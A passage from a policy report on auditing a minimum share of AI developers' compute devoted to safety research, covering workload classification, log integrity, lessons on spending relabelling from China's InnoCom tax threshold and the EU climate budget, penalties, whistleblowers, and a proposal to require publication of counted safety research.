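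The program was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of the 30-second samples that contained training, and mistook about 3 percent of the other samples for training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on workloads with the most difficult kinds of disguise, without having trained it on those kinds, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

This is encouraging, but the experiments were small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total, on machines with at most eight chips, while a frontier developer may train one model on tens of thousands of chips. The study did not cover the Amazon, Google and AMD chips that Anthropic also uses. Its results assume that nobody has tampered with the measurements.

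The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may leave less distinctive traces as they become more alike. Some apparently simple tests are already doubtful. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), training does not reliably use more precise numbers than inference. The paper considered it more promising to watch for changes to a model's weights in memory, and judged that this might be feasible within three years.

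Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would help only modestly with a safety-spending ratio, because safety work includes both. RLHF involves training, while monitoring and most evaluations are inference. If the base were research compute, an auditor would need to separate research from serving customers. The classifier could not do that either, because a research agent writing experimental code and a customer's agent writing a website both use inference. Customer bills and request logs would be a better guide to how much compute went to each.

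Classification would still be useful as a consistency check. If a developer reported that a cluster only served customers, but the chips' power use showed weeks of training, the auditor would know something in the accounts was wrong.

### Why logs cannot establish purpose

Suppose the alignment team runs a second job on 2,000 chips for five days and gives it the same "honesty-training" tag. In the first job, the researchers reward a model for admitting that it does not know an answer, and in the second they reward it for writing faster code. The two log entries differ only in job number and date. The chips' pattern of power use would also be much the same, because both jobs use the same training method.

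An auditor could tell the jobs apart by reading the code that scores the model's answers and looking at a sample of the training data. The project plan should include the team's reason for the run, and the results should show what the team measured. If the team planned to test honesty but recorded only coding scores, the tag was probably wrong. Reading all this takes far more skill and time than adding up chip-hours, and even then a dual-use project may be hard to classify.

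Logs are more useful for disproving a claim. If a developer reports 10 million chip-hours of interpretability research but the team's accounts contain only 6 million chip-hours of jobs, the claim is false unless some of the work ran elsewhere. An auditor can therefore use the log to set an upper limit on safety compute without judging the quality of the research. If a developer says it evaluated a model for hacking ability before releasing it, the auditor can also check whether any such job ran before the release date.

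An auditor also cannot use the log to divide a job that serves two purposes, because a run that combines capability and safety post-training appears as one total. If engineers repeat a small version of the run to estimate its incremental cost, the scheduler will at least record that the test took place and how many chips it used.

### Protecting the records from tampering

The developer normally controls its own logs. By default, only a system administrator can read or change Slurm's log file, so the developer can still alter it even though its researchers cannot.

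The developer could make later changes detectable by adding a fingerprint to each record. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If $r_i$ is the i-th record in the log and H is the program, the fingerprint is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing a record from March would change every later fingerprint. The developer could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every night. If the developer altered the March record in December, the recalculated fingerprints would no longer match the ones the auditor had kept. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the jobs, so sending them would give away no secrets.

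This method detects changes to a record, but not a record that was false from the start. A job logged with the wrong project tag would still have a valid fingerprint. The developer could also run jobs outside the scheduler, so the auditor needs to reconcile the log with invoices and available machine time.

Measurements from the chips need stronger protection, because an operator with full control of a machine could alter its reports. Rahman and Tajdari identify three requirements: the monitor must read the measurements by a route the operator cannot change, the machine must sign the data it sends, and the monitoring program must be able to show that nobody has replaced it. These requirements need secure hardware, and a software update cannot meet all of them.

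### Several suppliers

Cloud companies keep billing records that their customers cannot edit. These records are a valuable check on a developer's own logs, though they are not fully independent if the cloud company has invested in the developer. A cloud company normally cannot inspect its customers' code or data, so it can confirm how many chip-hours a developer rented but not how many went to safety.

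A large developer may rent compute from half a dozen suppliers, each of which sees only part of its use. Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could avoid a limit by splitting its work among several of them. Auditing a safety-spending ratio would require less cooperation, because each supplier could send its total for the developer directly to the auditor, who would add up the totals without showing any supplier another's figures.

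The auditor would first have to convert the totals to the same units. One supplier may bill by the chip and another by the eight-chip server, and some may bill for reserved time while others bill only for use. The auditor could also count the same capacity twice if one supplier resells another's.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Developers have good reason to keep job logs confidential. The logs record the size and timing of training runs, which a competitor could use to estimate when the next model will appear. Project names can reveal research ideas. The logs also identify individual researchers and record when they submitted jobs, including at night and at weekends.

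Most of this information need not leave the company. The developer can replace names with codes, let the auditor inspect the full records on its premises, and send the regulator only the totals. Some proposed methods would reveal even less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each workload, so that an outsider could check that the receipts added up to a data centre's total capacity. A receipt could also show that a particular kind of automated oversight was running while a model was in use, which might help verify spending on monitoring. Someone would still have to decide which workloads counted as safety work.

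Basic record-keeping should be cheap, because schedulers and billing departments already do it. Paying specialists to reconcile the records and read the code will probably cost more. Detailed technical monitoring can also be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari's method did not measurably slow the chips, but they report that a more intrusive method in another study added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time. If cost rises in proportion to running time, a $1 million job would cost at least $13 million with that method. No developer would accept this for routine work, though an auditor might use it on a very small sample.

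### What is available now

IFP, a Washington think tank, reviewed the technology for verifying AI compute in 2026 and concluded that none of it was mature. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the subject, even on an optimistic count. Testing is also expensive, since a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a suitable cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

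| Method | What it could establish | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs and supplier bills | The size, time and account of a job | In ordinary use |
| Site inspections | Whether particular chips are present and working | In use for export controls |
| Audits of the compute a cloud company supplies | Each customer's total use | Proposed, and perhaps possible within about a year |
| Classifying work from chip measurements | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on machines with up to eight chips |
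| Repeating a sample of jobs | Whether a job matches its description | In development |
| Receipts from secure hardware | Whether declared jobs account for all capacity | Proposed |
| A fully verifiable data centre | Whether these methods work together at an acceptable cost | Proposed |

American export rules already require certain approved data-centre operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald also mention that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is developing a scheme to make its compute use more transparent. Both measures concern where advanced chips are, who uses them and for what, so neither would show how much compute goes to safety research.

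Most of the unfinished technology is meant for agreements between parties that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China. IFP suggests that a government may be able to enforce limits on AI development within its own territory without any new technology, because it can threaten legal action. The same seems true of a safety-spending ratio. A law could require developers to keep their scheduler logs, launch scripts and project registers for several years, and punish them for falsifying any of these. Such a law would help a first audit more than waiting for secure chips would.

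## How is relabelling caught?

A developer can rename existing work as safety and still have an accurate compute log, because the log records the jobs that ran and the tags its staff chose for them. Governments have met the same problem in other fields when companies or public bodies had to reach a fixed spending share. The most useful evidence comes from a Chinese tax cut and the European Union's climate budget.

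### China's tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme gave a lower tax rate to companies that spent a large enough share of their sales on research. After a reform in 2008, the minimum share was 3 percent for companies with annual sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million), 4 percent for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million yuan, and 6 percent for smaller ones. Companies also needed enough graduates, research staff and high-tech products, and had to pass a special audit. Those that qualified paid 15 percent income tax instead of the standard 25 percent.

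Economists call such a sudden change in tax a notch. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million, or 2.9 percent of sales. Spending another 1 million yuan on research would bring the company to 3 percent and cut its tax bill by about 10 million. The company could do more research, or it could move 1 million yuan of existing costs into its research account.

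*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year. In 2011, unusually large numbers of companies reported research shares at or just above 3, 4 and 6 percent, and each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies had special low tax rates and did not cluster. They began to cluster at 3 percent once the reform removed those rates. These patterns are hard to explain by anything except the tax rule.

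### The bunching method, step by step

To measure the response, the researchers had to estimate how many companies would have reported each research share without the programme. Their method is called bunching estimation:

1. Sort the companies into narrow bins by research share and count the companies in each bin.
2. Mark off a region around the threshold where the programme may have changed what companies reported.
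3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside that region, and extend it across the region.
4. Adjust the region's edges until the number of companies missing below the threshold matches the surplus above it.
5. Compare the average research share in the region with the average that the curve implies.

For example, if the curve predicts 100 companies just below the threshold and 90 just above it, but the real counts are 60 and 130, about 40 companies have moved across.

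In the researchers' equation, $c_j$ is the number of companies in bin j, $d_j$ is the bin's research share, and $d^-$ and $d^+$ are the edges of the region:

$$c_j=\sum_{k=0}^{p}\beta_k\,d_j^{\,k}+\gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[d^-\le d_j\le d^+]+\nu_j$$

The first term is the smooth curve. The second lets each bin inside the region depart from the curve, and the last is random error.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the programme raised reported research in the region by about 25 percent among large companies in 2011, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones. Bunching could not show how much of the increase was real, because new research and relabelled costs both move a company above the threshold.

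### The matching fall in other costs

Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. The researchers therefore examined the other expenses in that category. Among large companies, these dropped at the threshold by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending required to qualify. Smaller companies showed similar drops at their own thresholds, and no group showed a drop at another group's threshold.

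The researchers found no sign that companies had manipulated their sales or other kinds of cost. China's tax authority keeps invoices from companies' business partners, which makes it hard to invent a purchase. But a company can still record a real salary under the wrong heading.

The drop may also have innocent causes, such as some companies shifting real resources from administration to research or starting to count research they had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their main estimates hardly changed, but they did not establish how much of it actually was.

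They then modelled how large companies choose between doing research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2 percent of the research reported under the programme was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3 percent for a company near the bottom of the distribution to 42.3 percent for one near the top. Companies with few good research opportunities relabelled more.

Relabelling can make up much more than 24.2 percent of the increase in reported research spending, because the 24.2 percent is a share of all reported spending. Suppose a company would have spent 2 percent of sales on research without the programme, but reports 3 percent. If 24.2 percent of the reported spending is relabelled, the company really spends 2.27 percent of sales on research. That is a real increase of 0.27 points out of the one point reported, so relabelling accounts for 73 percent of the increase.

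Relabelling also grew with the reward. In one simulation with a 6 percent threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. However, the researchers found that a threshold could work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is easy, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer companies. This advantage would be unusually large for an AI regulator, which could examine every developer every year.

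### Why bunching fails with a handful of developers

The Chinese study had tens of thousands of companies that reported research. Suppose that, without a law, a developer's safety ratio were equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 9 percent. The chance of it falling between 5 and 5.5 percent would be one in twelve. With 20,000 companies, about 1,670 would fall in that range, give or take about 40, so a cluster of 3,000 would be unmistakable. With six developers, at least two would fall there by chance about 8 percent of the time.

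Even that calculation requires knowing what the ratios would be without the law. Six points are far too few to fit a reliable curve, and the developers differ so much in size and business that one curve may not fit them all. Developers would also cluster just above a 5 percent minimum if they had honestly raised their spending to comply.

Dates inside a company's records are a better clue. Suppose a developer with a base of $6 billion is on course in November to finish the year at 4.6 percent. Entries made in December then reclassify $30 million of earlier spending as safety, which raises the final figure to 5.1 percent. Accountants make many legitimate corrections at the end of a year, so the timing alone doesn't prove relabelling, but an auditor should ask for the evidence behind each entry.

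### The EU's climate target

The EU committed itself to spending at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. Much of the budget served several aims, so officials gave each type of spending a weight of 100 percent for a significant contribution to climate goals, 40 percent for a moderate one, or 0 percent. If $E_k$ is the money for item k and $w_k$ is its weight, the climate share is

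$$\frac{\sum_k w_k E_k}{\sum_k E_k}$$

The European Commission, which runs the EU budget, reported that €216 billion, or 20.1 percent, of the 2014-2020 budget was climate spending. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) concluded that this total was at least €72 billion too high and that the real share was around 13 percent. More than 80 percent of the overstatement came from agriculture.

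| Spending | Reported as climate | Likely overstatement | Auditors' main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments tied to basic land-management rules | €17.5bn | €17.5bn | Farmers who broke the rules often faced no penalty |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | €16.1bn | €16.1bn | Not aimed directly at climate, and keeps up farm production |
| Village services and local development | €11.6bn | €11.6bn | Most sampled projects had no link to climate |
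| Organic farming | €7.5bn | €4.5bn | Lower yields may shift emissions elsewhere |
| Rail projects in the Connecting Europe Facility | €15.3bn | €9.2bn | Similar projects had a 40 percent weight in other funds |

The village projects show how useful a small sample can be. The auditors looked at 17 projects for basic services and village renewal, a category with a weight of 40 percent. Ten concerned local roads, and only two had any link to climate action.

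The Commission had also changed some weights retroactively, applying rules written for the next budget to past transport and energy projects in the Connecting Europe Facility. This raised their climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. The EU had passed its target by only 0.1 percentage points, or roughly €1 billion. Without the revision, the reported share would have been about 19.2 percent.

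The Commission also made simpler errors. It counted €1.5 billion of national governments' money as EU spending in one fund, and many of its figures were for planned or committed amounts that might never be spent. Its method also ignored harm to the climate, so a new road could count as zero but could not be subtracted from the total. A safety-spending ratio would have the same flaw if it gave full credit to a safety project that also sped up capability research.

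### The Commission's reply

In *Dépenses climatiques du budget 2014-2020 de l'UE* (2022), the European Commission accepted that the method was approximate but rejected the auditors' description of the reporting as unreliable. It argued that some approximation is unavoidable when officials combine programmes with different timetables and managers. It defended the 100 percent weight for rail and suggested that the 40 percent weight in other funds had, if anything, led to under-reporting. It corrected the error over national money and said the climate share was still above 20 percent in newer data.

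The Commission also said that its method for 2021–2027 would judge spending by its expected effects instead of its stated aim. A cycle path would get the same weight whether officials built it to cut emissions or to improve health. This would make similar projects easier to compare, although somebody would still have to predict the effects. The European Commission (2021) had already said that the farm rules encouraged farmers to adopt effective climate measures.

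The Council of the European Union, which is made up of national ministers, broadly agreed with the Commission's replies to the auditors. Its *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2022* (2022) took note of the auditors' findings and asked for a better method, but imposed no penalty.

The auditors call their figures indicative, and another reasonable set of weights would give a different total. But the Commission's defence does not explain why a category full of road projects earned climate credit. The Commission has a stronger case for updating old figures as information improves, but the body that had to reach the target also chose the weights and raised some of them after the money had been allocated. A safety law should have an independent agency set the weights before the year begins and apply any change only to later years.

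Weights would make an AI ratio easy to calculate. Take the developer with five projects and a base of $6 billion. If its $40 million interpretability study and $50 million misuse filter had weights of 100 percent, and its $200 million RLHF run, $60 million hacking evaluation and $150 million secure cluster had weights of 40 percent, its ratio would be

$$\frac{40+50+0.4\times(200+60+150)}{6{,}000}=4.2\%$$

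Raising the weight of the RLHF run to 100 percent would bring the ratio to 6.2 percent, above a 5 percent minimum. The middle weight could also inflate qualifying spending, because a $1 billion commercial training run with just enough safety work to earn 40 percent would add $400 million. A law could prevent this by capping the credit for any run at the cost of its identifiable safety work.

### India's social spending and NATO's wider target

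Since 2014, India has required companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes, such as education and health. The rules exclude a company's normal business activities and projects that benefit only its own employees. These exclusions remove many opportunities for relabelling, but an AI law could not exclude normal business activities, because making a model safe is part of an AI developer's normal business.

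India's experience also suggests that a minimum can lead companies that already exceed it to spend less. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found in 2018 that companies spending less than 2 percent before the law increased their social spending afterward, while those spending more reduced it. An AI regulator that checked only whether developers met the minimum could miss a similar decline.

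NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 percentage points must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 can go to a wider category that includes protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the defence industry. Countries already spend heavily on these, so they can fill part of the category by counting existing spending. Some Italian politicians suggested counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily, but the government later backed away from the idea.

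Governments can also widen what they count as core defence spending. A House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that Britain would have missed NATO's earlier 2 percent target if it had not changed what it counted, although NATO's guidelines allowed the changes. An AI law with a core category for safety research and a wider one for security and monitoring should therefore require the two totals to be published separately and not let a surplus in the wider category cover a shortfall in the core.

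### Five checks for AI safety

These cases suggest five checks that an AI regulator could combine.

| Check | What it catches | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline from before the law | Old work under a new heading | Safety work that the developer had failed to count |
| Reconciliation with financial accounts | Invented, double-counted or unspent money | Differences in timing or definitions |
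| A test for renamed teams and projects | New names for unchanged work | A team that kept its members but changed its work |
| Random deep audits | Relabelling that looks normal in the totals | Honest disagreement about dual-use research |
| Protected reports from staff | Instructions to relabel, and the reasons for them | Misunderstandings and grievances |

As a baseline, developers would have to use the law's definitions to classify their spending for at least one year that ended before the legislature debated the law. The auditor could then look for the pattern that appeared in the Chinese accounts. In this invented example, total research spending stays at $6 billion.

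| Category | Year before the law | First year of the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $180m | $330m | +$150m |
| Product testing | $400m | $290m | −$110m |
| Computer security | $250m | $215m | −$35m |
| All other research | $5,170m | $5,165m | −$5m |

The safety ratio has risen from 3 to 5.5 percent. The increase is suspicious because almost all of it came from the two categories easiest to rename, and almost none from capability research. A fall in other categories is not suspicious in itself, because when the total is fixed, they must shrink for safety to grow. The developer might still have a good explanation, for example that its product testers now look for dangerous abilities.

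The baseline should help auditors find relabelling without reducing the credit of developers that already spent heavily on safety.

**Financial accounts.** The auditor would match the reported safety total to payroll, supplier invoices, audited research expenses and compute records. This would have caught the national money in the EU's total and the amounts not yet spent. It would do little to stop relabelling, because a relabelled salary would still match the payroll. If a developer also claims a research tax credit, the auditor can compare what the developer told the tax authority and the safety regulator about the same project.

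**Renamed teams and projects.** Suppose a 40-person "product quality" team is renamed "model safety" but keeps its manager and 38 of its members. The auditor would compare the team's code, compute requests and test results from before and after the change, and ask who used its work. If the team still ran the same tests for the same product managers, the new name should not change how its spending is classified.

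Auditors need to compare the work as well as the people. After Anthropic's reassignments, a list of names would have shown only existing employees, so an auditor relying on it could have missed the change in their work. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake, because a company can hire new people to do its old product testing and call them a safety team.

**Random deep audits.** An auditor could adapt Britain's random tax audits by sampling projects within each company. Suppose a developer reports 100 safety projects of equal size and has relabelled ten of them. If the auditor examines 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

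$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}}\approx 90\%$$

An auditor who samples 20 of 100 projects has a good chance of discovering relabelling, but can't estimate its extent precisely. If the auditor found two relabelled projects among the 20, the true number among the 100 could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 30. A regulator should therefore enlarge the sample before recalculating the ratio.

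Some apparent relabelling will turn out to be a dispute over classification. A second reviewer could judge a doubtful project without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If two competent reviewers disagree, the developer probably made an honest mistake, even if the regulator rejects the claim.

### Reports from staff

An employee may know things that the accounts cannot show, such as a manager's instruction to tag a commercial run as safety before the end of the quarter. She may also know which records would prove it.

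An employee's information about amounts may be much less reliable. Paul Biddle's complaint about Stanford drew attention to real weaknesses in its overhead agreements, but his estimates were far above the final settlement. A regulator should treat an employee's report as a reason to examine particular records, and calculate any repayment from the records.

AI researchers have strong reasons to stay silent. Like Kahn's sources on OpenAI's compute pledge, they may fear for their jobs, and a public penalty could reduce the value of their shares.

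California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant or an engineer on a commercial training team would often know more about relabelling, but would usually fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a safety-spending law should name spending reports explicitly. It should also cover contractors and former employees, and forbid companies from cancelling the shares of people who report to the regulator or enforcing confidentiality agreements against them.

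The law could also reward whistleblowers. Under the US False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, a successful whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. A similar reward might persuade someone to risk a valuable shareholding, but it could also attract weak complaints about dual-use projects. It would be reasonable to pay only when the regulator proves that a developer knowingly misreported its spending.

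### Penalties, repayment and honest error

A large fixed fine for missing the minimum would recreate China's notch. A developer at 4.9 percent would have a strong reason to relabel a few million dollars, while a developer at 3 percent might give up on complying. If the penalty grew with the shortfall, both would gain from each extra dollar of real safety work.

For example, a developer with a base of $6 billion and a 5 percent minimum must show $300 million of qualifying spending. If the auditor accepts only $270 million, the developer could have to spend the missing $30 million on safety the following year. That money should be in addition to the next year's minimum, or the developer would only have postponed its obligation.

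Alternatively, an AI law could send an unexplained shortfall to a fund for independent safety research. India has had a similar rule since 2021. Its companies must transfer most of the money they were required to spend on social projects but did not to a public fund, although they can keep money for continuing projects in a separate account for up to three years. India's cap on the penalty would be far too low for an AI law, however. A company that fails to transfer the money pays a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees (little more than $100,000), whichever is less.

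Developers also need some protection from bad luck. Chen and colleagues point out that a company may relabel costs because unexpectedly high sales lowered its research share. An AI developer could have the same problem if it suddenly bought a lot of short-term compute in the autumn. India lets companies carry excess social spending forward for up to three years. With a similar rule, a developer could build up a reserve of safety spending in advance and would have less reason to relabel other costs as safety in December.

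Deliberate relabelling calls for a heavier penalty. If a developer gains G from a false claim and has a probability q of being caught, the penalty F makes the claim unprofitable on average only if

$$qF>G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad F>\frac{G}{q}$$

If relabelling saves a developer $30 million and the chance of detection is one in three, the penalty has to exceed $90 million to deter it. The False Claims Act takes a similar approach, generally allowing the government to recover three times its losses. Requiring a senior officer to sign the report would also help, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might treat even $90 million as a minor expense.

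To judge whether errors were honest, an auditor can check whether most of them raised the ratio. Careless mistakes should lower it about as often as they raise it. If ten unrelated errors were all due to carelessness, the chance that nine or more would raise the ratio is about 1 percent. Such a result would justify a wider investigation but would not prove fraud, because an ambiguous rule can lead honest staff to make the same favourable choice repeatedly.

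A developer that corrects an error before an audit begins should have to make up the shortfall but should not be fined. The regulator should also accept corrections that raise the ratio, provided the evidence dates from when the work took place. A developer that repeats an error the regulator has already explained should lose its protection from fines.

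## Could compulsory publication replace classification?

Most checks against relabelling eventually need someone to decide whether a project is really safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed avoiding most of these decisions by requiring developers to publish the research they count towards a safety minimum. Auditors would check whether the research had been published instead of judging its purpose. The group calls its proposals tentative. It wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development. It says that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger inspired this one.

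### What developers would have to do

The full version would require a developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. The developer could use the remaining 5 percent as it liked, including to train new models.

By default, the developer would publish the results of every job that ran on the safety compute, along with nearly all the code. An auditor could match each job in the compute logs to a published result. Because the rule covers every job, the developer would also have to publish experiments that failed or embarrassed it.

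A developer could instead donate the compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. It would then no longer choose the projects, provided the law excluded nonprofits that it controlled. But the nonprofits might struggle to use so much compute. A 25 percent minimum would have come to about $2.2 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and a 5 percent minimum to almost $450 million.

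### Why publication should discourage capability research

The AI Futures Project argues that a developer doing capability research on this compute would pay its full cost but share the benefits with every competitor. A companion document, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, gives an example. Many researchers think AI models are safer when they reason in text that people can read. A developer might want to try a method that made its model more capable but its reasoning less readable. If it had to publish the method, it would make its model harder to monitor in return for an advantage "immediately shared with all your competitors".

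That example assumes developers must publish nearly all their AI research. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, weaker forms of transparency would change developers' incentives much less. The proposed US law is one of these weaker forms, because developers could still use up to 5 percent of their compute for secret capability research.

Suppose a capability project needs $60 million of compute and would earn the developer $100 million if the result stayed secret. If the developer publishes, rivals make the same improvement and win back $90 million of that business. The developer would then earn only $10 million from a $60 million project, so it would not normally run the project.

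A legal minimum changes this calculation, because the developer has to spend the $60 million on published research anyway. If a safety project of the same size would earn it only $5 million, perhaps by reassuring customers, the capability project is still the better choice. Publication removes most of the reward for capability research, but the developer no longer saves money by avoiding it.

The result also depends on how much of the finding rivals can use. If a is the gain from keeping it secret, L is the loss when rivals can use all of it, and φ is the fraction they can use, the gain from publishing is

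$$a-\varphi L$$

With the figures above, the developer gains $10 million if rivals can use the whole finding and $55 million if they can use half. Rivals may get little from a method that depends on the developer's private data or cluster design. Even the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would leave model weights, much of the training data and some training settings unpublished. A developer could therefore publish a general method but withhold the settings that make it work well.

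The proposal sets no deadline for publication, so a developer could keep much of its advantage by using a finding for six months before publishing it. A law could require publication within a month of a job's end or before the developer uses the finding in a product, whichever comes first.

### Published work that is not safety research

A rule that checked only publication would let a developer count spending on work unrelated to safety toward the minimum. The developer could use its AI models to search for new drugs or prove mathematical theorems, and publish everything. That work might be valuable and excellent publicity, and publishing it would give rivals little help in building better models.

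A company could also publish safety research of very little value. The minimum applies to compute, not staff, so two engineers could use up millions of chip-hours by running the same tests on hundreds of slightly different models. Publishing the code and results would satisfy the requirement even if nobody read them.

Publication offers some protection against this. Outside researchers could see that the work was worthless and embarrass the company, and rivals would have the knowledge and the motive to complain. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of METR, makes a similar argument about wider transparency, which is that regulators don't have to write a precise rule for every case if outsiders can see what a company is doing. But embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company that saves hundreds of millions of dollars of useful compute.

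An auditor could exclude the drug research by asking whether it concerns AI safety at all, which is much easier than separating safety from capability in a dual-use project. Repetitive tests are harder to exclude because they do concern safety, so an auditor would have to judge whether they were worth doing.

### Starting at 5 percent

The AI Futures Project is unsure how much developers should have to publish. If they had to publish everything, they would probably keep their production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, and the results might not apply to the models people actually use. The group therefore proposes to introduce the rule in stages:

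1. Set the minimum at about 5 percent of compute.
2. Require developers to publish all results and code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Let safety researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that developers still published any capability progress.
4. Adjust the rules until the research produces safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the minimum to about 25 percent.

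The group also recommends that the government and companies pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out what developers should publish.

Approved exceptions are a sensible way to handle production code, but they bring back some of the classification that publication was meant to avoid, because an auditor has to recognise capability progress to decide whether a redaction hides it. The auditor would at least face this question only for the redacted parts of projects.

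The final stage requires a measure of safety progress, but the proposal does not include one. For capability, the group suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to manipulate. No comparable index exists for safety, and Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate closely with capability. A panel of researchers could assess a year's published work as a whole, which would be easier than classifying every project but would still depend on the panel's judgment.

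A successful trial at 5 percent would also be weak evidence of what would happen at 25 percent. In the table below, 70 percent of compute always goes to customers, and five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability research.

| Published safety research | Capability research | Spillover from safety | Boost to capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
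| 15% | 15% | 3% | 20% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

A 4 percent boost would be almost impossible to detect in a capability index, which also rises when developers buy more chips or find better algorithms. It would be safer to raise the minimum in several steps, and to have auditors check at each step which published findings the developers' production teams had adopted.

### How much spillover matters in Gan's model

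Gan used 13 versions of his scenario to test what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares of compute before it knows how well safety research works. In the ten versions where safety work did not advance capability, committing in advance raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with using the best constant shares for that version. In the other three, each unit of safety compute advanced capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute, and the increase reached 5.9 points at his main limit on the services customers could lose.

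These figures come from a calibrated scenario, not from data. Gan took the main judgments about risk from the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and he assumed the size of the spillover. His model contains only one developer, so it cannot predict how publication would affect competition. It still gives a reason to measure spillover before setting a high minimum, because in his main comparison, knowing whether spillover was present removed the whole gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it.

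In Gan's model, customers lose less from safety work that also advances capability, because better models arrive sooner, so a well-informed regulator would require more of it. The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability progress, so it would raise the minimum only once this spillover seemed small. Legislators would have to choose between these approaches before they could tell a regulator how to respond to a measurement of spillover.

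### Dangerous findings and foreign competitors

Developers should keep some safety findings secret, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, or a flaw that lets AI agents avoid monitoring. Developers could redact these findings from what they publish, but then outsiders could not check some of the most important safety work.

Delayed publication would work for a flaw that the developer can repair. It would be less useful for knowledge about weapons, because that knowledge may stay dangerous for years.

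Monitoring is especially hard to publish because its records can contain customers' private conversations, and disclosing the detection methods could help people evade them. Without a broad exception, a developer could not count much of its monitoring towards the minimum.

METR's experience shows how much redaction can slow outside scrutiny. For its Frontier Risk Report on several AI companies, METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to share was relevant to misalignment risk. The companies could redact what they had supplied, and Planned Obsolescence says that for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all of it. The AI Futures Project's plan is better in this respect because it would let auditors, rather than the companies, decide what to redact.

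Publication would also help foreign developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, stolen secrets, and blog posts about promising techniques. Any capability finding in published safety research would reach them as soon as it reached American rivals.

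The AI Futures Project limits its US publication rule to safety research partly because it thinks that publishing all US AI research would be less desirable without an international agreement. It says how much less desirable depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which concerns such an agreement, guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if developers published nearly everything. Its guess falls only to 47 percent if the work takes place inside secure sites and outsiders see only redacted reports, mainly because researchers could still come and go. It falls to 14 percent if the researchers are also confined to the sites. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, but they suggest that redaction alone would protect less than a developer might hope.

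### Auditors who judge the work

The AI Futures Project's alternative, in which auditors classify private safety research and estimate the value of any capability findings, handles the hardest cases better than compulsory publication does. Safety teams could work on production models without leaking their code, and dangerous findings could stay secret. But the developer would keep every capability finding, so it would have a strong reason to choose safety projects likely to produce them. Its researchers would also usually know better than the auditors what those findings were worth.

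Published reactions to the proposal seem to have dealt mostly with other parts of it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a minimum share of compute for safety appealed to him, but that there were "obvious problems pinning down what that means". He was more interested in requiring developers to show that their models were safe. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and another that companies can withdraw auditors' access when an audit starts to constrain them. A third wanted safety research to include the welfare of AI models. Under a pure publication rule, a developer could count welfare research without anyone having to decide whether it is safety research.

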